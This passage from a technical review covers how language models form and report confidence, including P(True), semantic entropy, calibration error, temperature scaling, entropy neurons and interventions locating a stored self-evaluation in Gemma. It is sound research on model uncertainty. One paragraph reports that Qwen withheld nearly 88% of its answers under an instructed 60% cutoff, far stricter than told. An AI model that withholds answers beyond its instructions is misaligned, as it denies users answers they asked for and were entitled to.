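Another method gives the model a second input, containing the question, the answer "Canberra" and a request to say whether that answer is true or false. The researcher reads the probability that the next token is "True". Steyvers and Peters trace this method, known as P(True), to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. Phalod's version pools the logits of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", does the same for "False", and calculates

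$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{True}}-z_{\text{False}})}}$$

A difference of 2 between the pooled logits gives a confidence of 0.88. The check can't change the first answer, which is already fixed, but requires running the model again.

The extra run is sometimes worthwhile. On ARC-Challenge, a test of reasoning and knowledge, P(True) separated Qwen-7B's right answers from its wrong ones much better than averaged token probabilities did (AUROC 0.886 versus 0.555). But on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it lowered the AUROC of the small model TinyLlama from 0.562 to 0.363, meaning that TinyLlama tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. One likely reason is that a model that has learned a misconception will also use it to check its answer. The wording of the request also affects the results. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.548 with one version and 0.620 with another.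 On TruthfulQA, adding up the token log-probabilities often worked better than P(True), without a second run.

Verbal confidence also comes from asking the model, but the model writes the score itself, as in "90%". The researcher reads this text and ignores the probabilities the model assigned to the possible scores. The model could write "90%" even if it gave that score a probability of only 0.4 and "80%" a probability of 0.35.

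Asking for a confidence score after the model has answered can't change that answer. If the original prompt asks for both, the model generates its answer from text that includes the request for a score, so the answer may be different. If the model gives the score first, the answer can also depend on the score. Steyvers and Peters report that verbal confidence generally distinguishes correct from incorrect answers less well than token likelihoods do.

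### Agreement across samples

A model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities can give different answers to the same question. A researcher can therefore ask the question ten times and use the share of responses that give a particular answer as the confidence in that answer. If seven of the ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are "Canberra", the confidence score for Canberra is 0.7.

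This requires a decision about which answers match. Suppose four answers are "Canberra", three are "It's Canberra" and three are "Sydney". Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. With $p_g$ as the share of answers in group $g$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

Entropy is zero when every answer is in the same group, and it rises as the answers spread across more groups. Treating the three wordings as separate groups gives an entropy of 1.09, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.61. Seven of the ten samples name one city and three name another, and the rest of the variation is in phrasing.

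Steyvers and Peters point out that judging a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agree resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind are consistent. Consistency can mislead in both cases. A model that has wrongly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney could say so ten times out of ten. The samples will also agree if the software always picks the most probable token, even when the second most probable was almost as likely.

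*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) tested semantic entropy on answers based on retrieved documents. The measure barely distinguished grounded answers from made-up ones, with AUROCs of 0.60 for Mistral-7B and 0.53 for Llama-2-7B.

Many systems sample several answers and return the most common one, so the same samples determine both the answer and its confidence score. If the model has already given its answer, taking more samples does not change it.

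### Expected calibration error

Scores from any method may be too high or too low on average. The most common measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE).

To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For $N$ answers, with $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

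$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here is an example with 100 answers.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 0.84 | 0.70 | | **0.14** |

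The ECE is 0.14, and most of it comes from the answers with the highest confidence.

Averaging within bins can hide errors that cancel out. For example, a model might be 80% confident in every answer on a test with equal numbers of history and chemistry questions. If it gets all the history questions and 60% of the chemistry questions right, its ECE is zero, even though it is underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry.

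Calibration also depends on how a model was trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts from theory that many models trained only to predict text are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. It also predicts that later reinforcement learning, or reasoning before the answer, can break this calibration.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

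$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the logits for Canberra and Sydney are 4 and 0, the softmax gives Canberra a probability of 0.98. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 turns them into 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. Canberra still has the higher logit, so the answer is the same. A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident.

To choose the temperature $T$, an engineer tries different values on questions with known answers and keeps the one that makes the confidence scores fit those answers best. Phalod set aside a fifth of the questions for this. *DiCal* (2026) describes a method that needs no labeled answers because it fits $T$ using the predictions the model made before its later training.

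When there are only two options, temperature scaling does not change how questions rank by confidence. Confidence depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits, and temperature scaling divides every difference by the same number, which keeps them in order. The AUROC therefore stays the same, while the ECE can fall.

With three or more options, changing the temperature can change which question the model is more confident on. Suppose one question has logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another has logits of 2, 0 and 0. The top answers have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79, so the model is more confident on the second question. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 changes these probabilities to 0.54 and 0.45, so the model is now more confident on the first. This happens because a higher temperature gives more probability to unlikely options, and the second question has two of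 them with logits only 2 below the highest.

One temperature also can't correct different errors on different subjects. In the history and chemistry example, any temperature that lowers the chemistry scores also lowers the history scores, which were already too low. In tests of 12 models, *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) found that temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often worsened it on groups of questions where the models were already well calibrated.

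### Temperature and precision

The inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$ multiplies the logits, much as precision multiplies prediction errors. The resemblance is closer in Parr and Friston's model of choices among unordered alternatives, which raises the probabilities in a table to the power of the sensory precision $\zeta$. This is the same as multiplying their logarithms by $\zeta$ before a softmax.

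But the inverse temperature multiplies the final logits, while the precision of evidence multiplies only the evidence. Suppose a model has to choose between an answer it learned in training and an answer from a document in its input. In an idealized case, training contributes −2 and the document contributes +3 to the logit difference in favor of the document's answer. The total is 1, so the document's answer has a probability of 0.73.

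Halving the document's precision changes the total to −0.5, so the probability falls to 0.38 and the model switches to the answer it learned in training. Setting the temperature to 2 instead halves both contributions, so the total is 0.5, the probability is 0.62, and the model keeps the document's answer. Temperature therefore cannot make a model rely less on one source and more on another.

When a temperature is fitted after training, the corrected probabilities are never fed back into the network. The rescaled scores in the earlier spreadsheet example were likewise not used in any further computation.

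A sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random, does affect the model's later predictions, because the chosen tokens become part of its next input. It resembles the inverse of policy precision, since raising it makes the software favor the best-rated token less strongly. The two uses of temperature are easy to confuse. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that systems such as OpenAI's typically report log-probabilities for a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the software used to choose the tokens.

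*Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (Gamal Eldin, 2026) distinguishes descriptive uncertainty, which carries information about a system's errors, from regulatory uncertainty, which affects the system's later state or the energy it uses. A language model's weights are fixed while it answers questions, so the entropy of its output could distinguish right answers from wrong ones perfectly without changing the weights.

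This is correct, but it would be true of any network with frozen weights. The small recurrent networks that Foucault and Meyniel studied also had frozen weights, yet a precision signal in their activity still controlled how fast their predictions changed. A language model might do something similar with the text in its input. Gamal Eldin leaves open whether self-correction during reasoning should count as a limited case of regulation.

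### Neurons that change confidence from inside

Some parts of a language model adjust its confidence before the output. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, a small group of neurons in the last layer. They found these neurons in five families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers, called a vector. At the end, a step called LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and a final matrix turns it into logits. This matrix maps some directions in the vector to nearly zero, and entropy neurons add mainly to those directions. Their output has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes the vector longer. LayerNorm then shrinks the whole vector more, including the part that determines the logits.

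Suppose the useful part has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, in an ignored direction. The total length becomes 5, so after rescaling, the useful part is three fifths as long as it would have been. Logits of 4 and 0 become 2.4 and 0, and the top answer's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.92. This has the same effect as a temperature of about 1.67, except that the network sets it separately for every token.

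Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activity with its average value, once normally and once with LayerNorm held constant. Holding LayerNorm constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect of the replacement for the entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its normal size.

These neurons seem to work as a hedge. The strongest one in GPT-2 Small slightly worsened correct predictions but limited the penalty for confident mistakes. It was particularly active on repeated text, where the model is usually most confident. Capping the neuron's activity at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%.

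The study also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This is closer in form to changing the precision of a prior, because it changes how much the model relies on one source of information, overall token frequency. One of these neurons lowered the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens, since the model tended to predict them too often.

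Later work supports this mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced LayerNorm in GPT-2 models with a fixed rescaling and briefly retrained them. In the medium-sized model, the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on predictions, and the model became overconfident, with its ECE rising from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think losing these neurons only partly explains the overconfidence, because the rest of the network also had to work without normalization.

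Kuleshova and colleagues found that entropy neurons can make a correct answer look uncertain when a model copies it from a retrieved document. The attention heads that copy from earlier text help the model to answer, and removing them made correct answers less likely and raised entropy. But the same heads activate entropy neurons, which push entropy back up. The researchers therefore reduce the entropy score when the copying heads are active. For Llama-2-7B on questions with retrieved text, the adjusted score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the highest token entropy, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

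Entropy neurons may sometimes also affect the answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. The small model Phi-1.5 normally completed the Kentucky sentence with "English", but with 12 entropy neurons disabled it wrote "Japanese".

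When Phi-1.5 had originally answered from its own knowledge, disabling the neurons made it switch to the false statement in the text in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. When its original answer had matched neither its own knowledge nor the text, it switched in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The overall effect was also less clear in two of the other models. Most of the evidence still suggests that these neurons change how confident a model is in an answer far more than which answer it gives.

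A network can also contain information about its own entropy that hardly affects the output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports an example in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state to test its effect. Steering the model's representation of its output entropy across a range of 0.93 changed actual entropy by only 0.04 on chat text. Steering its representation of surprise had a much larger effect.

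### Do logits behave like a decision variable?

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked whether the difference between two answers' logits is the kind of evidence measure an ideal statistical observer would use, or only a rough preference that happens to predict correctness. Either could be well calibrated after temperature scaling.

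The statistical observer works like the person in the earlier example who judged from a thermometer whether a room was above 22 degrees. The thermometer reading is a decision variable because it determines both the choice and the confidence in it. In the study, models that accept images judged which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was angular or round. The sign of the logit difference between the two answers gave the choice, and its size served as the confidence.

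If the logit difference behaves like the observer's decision variable, it should show four signatures:

1. The model chooses an option more often as the image favors it more strongly.
2. The logit difference moves steadily toward that option as well.
3. Among images of equal difficulty, larger logit differences go with more correct answers.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

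The last signature, that the observer is less confident in its errors when the question is easy, is the least intuitive. Suppose the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the room is at 22.5, readings on the correct side of the 22-degree boundary are on average 1.8 degrees from it, and those on the wrong side are 1.4 degrees from it. If the room is at 26, correct readings are on average 4.1 degrees from the boundary. Wrong readings are now rare and on average only 0.7 degrees from it, so the observer is less confident in its errors than when the room is at 22.5.

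A language model has no such noise, because it calculates the same logits every time it receives the same image. The researchers instead made many images with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a circle.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures on all three tasks. The general pattern also appeared in two versions of Google's Gemma and in Gemini Flash 3, which reasons before answering. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on circle size because the model performed close to chance. The only exception in the results they analyzed was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where its confidence on errors stayed flat instead of falling.

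The signatures also appeared outside image tasks. Qwen compared the populations of 50,000 pairs of cities and got only 61.8% right, but as the population gap grew, its logit difference still rose on correct trials and fell on errors.

The full pattern did not appear in more complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes containing many objects, such as whether two groups had the same number of objects. Larger logit differences still predicted correct answers after the researchers accounted for blur. But as the images became clearer, confidence in wrong answers stayed about the same in three of the four analyses and rose in the fourth.

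Kumaran and colleagues consider this result unresolved. Blur removes information without favoring either answer, so they don't know what an ideal observer would do with these images. Their position is reasonable, but it means this setting provides no positive evidence for treating the logit difference as an ideal observer's decision variable.

Even all four signatures together would not show that a model takes the reliability of evidence into account. In the earlier thermometer formula, confidence depends on both the thermometer's precision and the reading's distance from 22. An observer who used only the distance would show the same four signatures as long as precision stayed constant. Kumaran and colleagues say that telling these possibilities apart would require changing reliability independently of the strength of the evidence.

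They also let Qwen withhold its answers on the contrast task, telling it to answer only if it thought it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it gave were correct. The logit difference was a better predictor of which answers it withheld than the actual contrast was (AUROC 0.840 compared with 0.796). But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also correct, so the model ranked its answers well while applying a far stricter cutoff than instructed. They did not alter the logit difference to test whether the decisions would change.

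### Software that acts on confidence

Software outside the model can also use a confidence score to decide how much more text the model generates. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to models that solve a problem many times and choose the answer by vote. Each attempt is called a reasoning trace, and ordinary voting counts every trace equally, even those with faulty reasoning.

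Their method, DeepConf, starts by scoring each position in a trace. The confidence $C$ at a position is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

Low probabilities raise this score because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others must have very little. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69. The software averages these scores over stretches of a trace, often 2,048 tokens long, because an average over the whole trace could hide a short section where the reasoning broke down.

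Once all the traces are complete, the software can keep the most confident ones and weight their votes by confidence. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 91.8% of the problems with single traces and 97.0% with an ordinary vote among 512 traces. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised the score to 99.9%.

Most of the benefit came from discarding traces. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any traces changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and test. Discarding traces can lower accuracy when the model has high confidence in wrong answers. The same selection method that worked well on AIME reduced GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9% on another competition, HMMT 2025.

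DeepConf can also save computation by stopping traces early. It first lets the model finish 16 traces and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then stops any new trace when the confidence of a recent stretch falls below that threshold, and starts no new ones once at least 95% of the weighted vote favors one answer. On AIME 2025, the strictest version cut the number of tokens GPT-OSS-120B generated by 84.7% and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for ordinary voting.

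The weights in this vote resemble precision in that they estimate how reliable each trace is and affect the result before the system settles on an answer. But the software calculates the scores, sets the threshold and counts the votes. Gamal Eldin calls this kind of regulation external, because an outside process reads the signal and acts on it. The model never receives the scores, and without the software it would have continued the traces that DeepConf stopped.

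## When a model forms the confidence it states

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" and the user then asks how confident it is. The model might make up a number only at that point, since nothing required one earlier. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers.

They compared two hypotheses about when the model evaluates its answer. Under just-in-time computation, the model does this only when it reaches the request for its confidence, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under cached retrieval, the model forms an evaluation as the answer ends, stores it, and retrieves it if a request comes.

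### The token after the answer

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token in its input. Information can move only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's vector cannot depend on anything that comes after it.

In the main prompt, a line break separated the answer from the instructions for rating it. The line break is a separate token, and its vector cannot contain anything about the instructions because they come after it. If that vector already holds an evaluation that affects the rating, the model had started evaluating the answer before it was asked for a rating.

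The prompt began by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, which might have hinted that an evaluation was coming. The group's later study of error detection found a similar signal with only the question and the answer before the line break, so the hint probably doesn't explain the results.

Gemma answered trivia questions and then, without any reasoning, rated each answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It got 77.4% of the answers right, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71. The model wrote its rating right after the last token of the prompt, a colon. The researchers intervened at the line break and at this colon, and used the token right after the line break as a control.

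### Five interventions

The researchers began with activation steering. Using only trials with correct answers, they averaged the vectors from 25 trials with very high ratings and subtracted the average from 25 with very low ratings. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. If the model used just-in-time computation, the line break would hold no evaluation to alter, and steering there should have had no effect. Steering had no effect at the control token or at the token just before the answer, whose vector produces the answer's first token.

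For activation patching, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so the model could no longer tell what it had answered. On 200 questions with high ratings, the ratings fell to the lowest step. The researchers then restored the original vector at one token in one layer and measured how much of the lost confidence returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{corrupted}}$$

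If the model evaluates the answer only on request, restoring the line break should not recover the lost confidence, because the answer itself is still scrambled. But restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of it, compared with −1.4% at the control token. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but both hypotheses predict this, since the rating comes directly from the colon's vector.

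Noising tests whether the model needs a vector. The researchers replaced the vector at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This should disrupt the ratings if the model retrieves a cached confidence, but not if it computes confidence just in time. The replacement partially disrupted the ratings, while the same replacement at the control token had no effect.

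These three results could also occur if the line break held only a summary of the answer, which the model evaluated later. To test this, the researchers moved the line break's vector from one trial (the donor) into another, keeping the second trial's question and answer unchanged. If the vector held only the answer's content, the disruption should not depend on the model's confidence in the donor trial, but if it held an evaluation, the rating should move toward the donor's. Ratings rose when the donor's confidence was higher and fell when it was lower, and they changed more than when the two trials had similar confidence. This is the most informative of the five experiments because it distinguishes an evaluation of the answer from the answer itself.

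The last experiment blocked attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, in a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Just-in-time computation predicts that blocking the path from the question and answer to the final colon should disrupt the ratings. Doing so changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking the path from the control token. Blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed about 21%, and blocking the path from the answer to the line break changed about 20%.

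The layers in which each intervention had its largest effect also fit cached retrieval, because the line break always came first:

| Intervention | Line break | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 25 | after 30 |
| Noising | 25 | after 30 |
| Swapping | 26 | later than the line break |
| Blocking what the token reads | 22–28 (the answer) | 30–36 (the line break) |

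The model may still do some of the evaluation on request. The full prompt had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon. When the researchers stopped every token after the answer from attending to it, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. Some information about the answer therefore reaches the rating through the instructions, and much of that text comes after the request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route but not the only one. Their results show that this route exists, but a 24% recovery and a 40% change rate are weak support for calling it dominant.

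The main pattern also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100, on mathematics problems, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, swapping produced only a trend. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, gave similar results for patching and swapping, but noising the line break had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through its reasoning text, so the model could probably still use that information when the line break was noised.

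### Beyond token probabilities

A stored evaluation could still be just a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. To check, the researchers summarized those probabilities in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the probability of the first token. Together these explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Adding the line break's vector raised this to about 48%.

The model may not use the information behind the extra 38 percentage points. That figure comes from layer 40, but information moves from the line break to the final colon mainly in layers 30 to 36. The researchers could also predict ratings from the control token, where interventions had no effect. The six summaries cover only the tokens the model wrote and leave out how probable the alternatives were, which could account for some of the difference.

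Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five models' answers fixed and measured the answers' probabilities after different prompts. The probabilities predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Kumaran and colleagues used probabilities from the prompt that produced the answers, so an uninformative prompt probably doesn't explain their low figure of 10%.

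Altering the vector at the token before the answer did not change the rating, even though that vector produces the start of the answer. This is separate evidence for the same conclusion. It fits a second-order model of confidence, in which the evaluation uses a signal partly distinct from the one behind the choice.

### Detecting and correcting errors

If the evaluation is partly separate, it should sometimes disagree with the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. In a new prompt, they showed the model each answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. They then showed it this verdict and asked it to answer the question again.

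Token probabilities predicted the verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding verbal confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, token probabilities did no better than chance (0.481), while verbal confidence alone reached 0.737. Verbal confidence and the verdicts therefore share information that token probabilities lack.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a first-order system could not detect its own errors, because it always chooses the answer it finds most probable. That holds with two options, but trivia questions have many possible answers. A model could give "Canberra" a probability of 30% and every other city less, and it would be right to say that its best answer is probably wrong. So the evidence for a second-order signal is the gap between ratings and token probabilities, and error detection alone would not be enough.

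The vector at the line break predicted the verdicts better than the ratings did. Among wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for token probabilities and verbal confidence combined. The researchers conclude that the model's report leaves out part of its internal evaluation. But the vector may have done better partly because it simply came from the same run as the verdict, while the rating came from an earlier run with a different prompt.

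They also tested whether the signal showed which errors the model could fix. Gemma changed a wrong answer in 856 cases. Verbal confidence and the other outputs could not predict whether the new answer would be right (a combined AUROC of 0.475), but the line break's vector was slightly predictive (0.614). In Qwen the figures were 0.575 and 0.679. The vector did much better, at 0.862, when Gemma's task was to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. But a readout trained to find fixable errors in one task was close to chance in the other, so there is no sign of a general signal that an error is fixable.

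To test whether the information at the line break has a causal role in error detection, the researchers scrambled the answer as before. They measured error detection with $d'$, which is zero when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. Scrambling lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line-break information at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Removing the line-break information lowered $d'$ only when the researchers also removed the information at the answer's last token. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with only the last token's information removed and 0.31 with both removed.

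The two tokens therefore seem to carry overlapping information. The patching result is also ambiguous, because restoring the line break might bring back the content of the answer as well as an evaluation of it. The swap experiment resolved this ambiguity for ratings, but the researchers did not report a swap for verdicts.

Gemma often failed to catch its errors, endorsing 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its correct ones. Second attempts raised its accuracy only from 75.5% to 79.2%, and the stored signal may not account for all of that gain. The prompt for the first answer prohibited reasoning, but the second answers often included reasoning, which can improve an answer by itself.

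One reason for the 68% is that a model's own mistakes are usually ones it finds plausible. On a subset of 1,929 questions, Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers. When the researchers showed it wrong answers from "the candidate", it endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Authorship may matter too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that one group of wrong answers received confidence near zero when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they came from the assistant.

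### Evidence from other groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, carried out both studies. The results from Qwen and Magistral make it less likely that the pattern is specific to one model, but the same group produced them.

Several other groups have found that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stores an evaluation of its answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question, and the distribution of their ratings often barely changed. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied two models that accept images, and hid the model's reasoning and answer from the stage that produced the rating. Confidence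 fell modestly as they hid up to three quarters of the text, but rose again when they hid all of it.

Gemma 3 27B behaved differently, with an average confidence of 0.31 for the plausible wrong answers from "the candidate", 0.12 for the clearly wrong ones and 0.06 for the unrelated ones. Its ratings were also more informative to begin with. In Seo and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, the AUROC was only 0.53 for Gemma 2 and 0.56 for Llama, so those models may have done little useful evaluation of their answers. Both reached 0.77 after training that made confidence depend on the answer. Cached retrieval may therefore describe some models much better than others.

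Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components in two 3-billion-parameter models. These components are mostly in middle and late layers and act at the final token of the request. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections removed 74–79% of the models' preference for high scores over low ones. The components responded to the answer, but largely regardless of whether it was correct. Cached retrieval is still possible, since late components could inflate an evaluation that the model had stored earlier. The stated score would then be partly a default toward high numbers.

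In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) also found that steering controls stated confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, it moved average confidence on one test from 18.9% to 88.3%. However, in Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction that tracked stated confidence was nearly at right angles to the one that tracked accuracy. The model contained good information about whether it would be right, but its stated confidence mostly did not reflect it. This is less flattering than the "sophisticated self-evaluation" that Kumaran and colleagues describe. In the steering experiments, the models rated their confidence without answering, so the results do not show when a model evaluates an answer.

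Numeric scores may be an especially poor measure of a model's uncertainty. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B puzzles, some with no definite answer, that asked which box held an object. Strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty made the model hedge, with words such as "might", in 32 of 34 cases where it had wrongly sounded certain. The same change lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident numeric scores, because the model already gave the top score a probability of about 95%.

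None of these groups repeated the interventions at the line break. Their work supports the idea that researchers can steer stated confidence along an internal direction, but the claim that models generally store an evaluation after answering still rests on one group's experiments.

### The stored signal and precision

The four tests from the first section show how far this signal is from precision. Its target is the correctness of an answer. Gemma's confidence fell from 0.31 to 0.06 when only the proposed answer changed, but a source's reliability would not depend on which answer someone proposed.

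The signal also comes too late to have weighted the evidence behind the answer. Confidence formed before a model starts thinking might come early enough. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes this confidence, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence in the answer it eventually gives. The distinction is less sharp in a reasoning model. Magistral's vectors contained more and more information about its eventual rating as it reasoned, so some of that information existed before the final answer. The researchers did not test whether this information changed the reasoning.

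On belief change, steering the signal upward raised the ratings and steering it downward lowered them. The friend's whisper in the thermometer example would have the same effect. None of these experiments varied the evidence to check whether the effect scales with it. The experiments also didn't test learning in the sense of changed weights, because the models' weights stayed fixed.

The signal can still affect what a model does after answering. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. The prompt for the second attempt included the verdict, so the model could have been responding to the written "N" or "Y". But among the wrong answers it had endorsed, where the written verdict was always "Y", the line break's vector still predicted which ones it would change (AUROC 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the model's outputs). This is a correlation. Testing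 for causation would require altering the signal and checking whether the model's decision changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with decisions to abstain.

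## Whether internal confidence decides what a model does with its answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence controls its choice to give or withhold an answer. They measured models' confidence, let the models abstain, altered one model's internal state by steering, and finally told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

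### Free choice

The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 questions with four options each and could not abstain. The researchers calculated log-probability confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, after temperature scaling. In a separate run, they showed the model its answer and asked for its verbal confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

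The second phase repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain in the second. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues call this an implicit threshold because nobody had told the model what threshold to use.

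They also tried to predict abstention from the question's difficulty, wording and topic, and from how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, but it was far from a complete explanation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is perfect prediction. Because the first two phases measured confidence without changing it, something else could have influenced both the confidence and the choice to abstain.

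### Steering the choice

The third phase used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. To find a direction to add to the model's internal state, the researchers ranked questions from the second phase by margin, the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. They took 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, and subtracted the average internal state for the low-margin questions from the average for the high-margin ones. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

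Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 other questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

The researchers then estimated how steering had produced the effect. They attributed about 67% of it to redistributed confidence, in which probability moved between the abstention option and the real answers. A changed decision rule accounted for about 26%, making the model more or less likely to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

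This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is unclear what, because of how the researchers built the direction. In the high-margin group, the model's average confidence was 0.64 in its answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differed in how much the model favored abstaining as well as in how sure it was of its answer. A direction that represented only "choose option 5" could have had much the same effect.

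The 67% figure doesn't establish whether internal confidence decides what Gemma does with its answer. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer. Moving probability from the real answers to abstention changes the choice whether or not those probabilities reflect a judgment about correctness. A cleaner test would derive the direction from a run in which the model couldn't abstain, as a later study did.

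### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently and to answer only if it was more than $T$ percent confident. The researchers varied $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They describe the choice with this rule:

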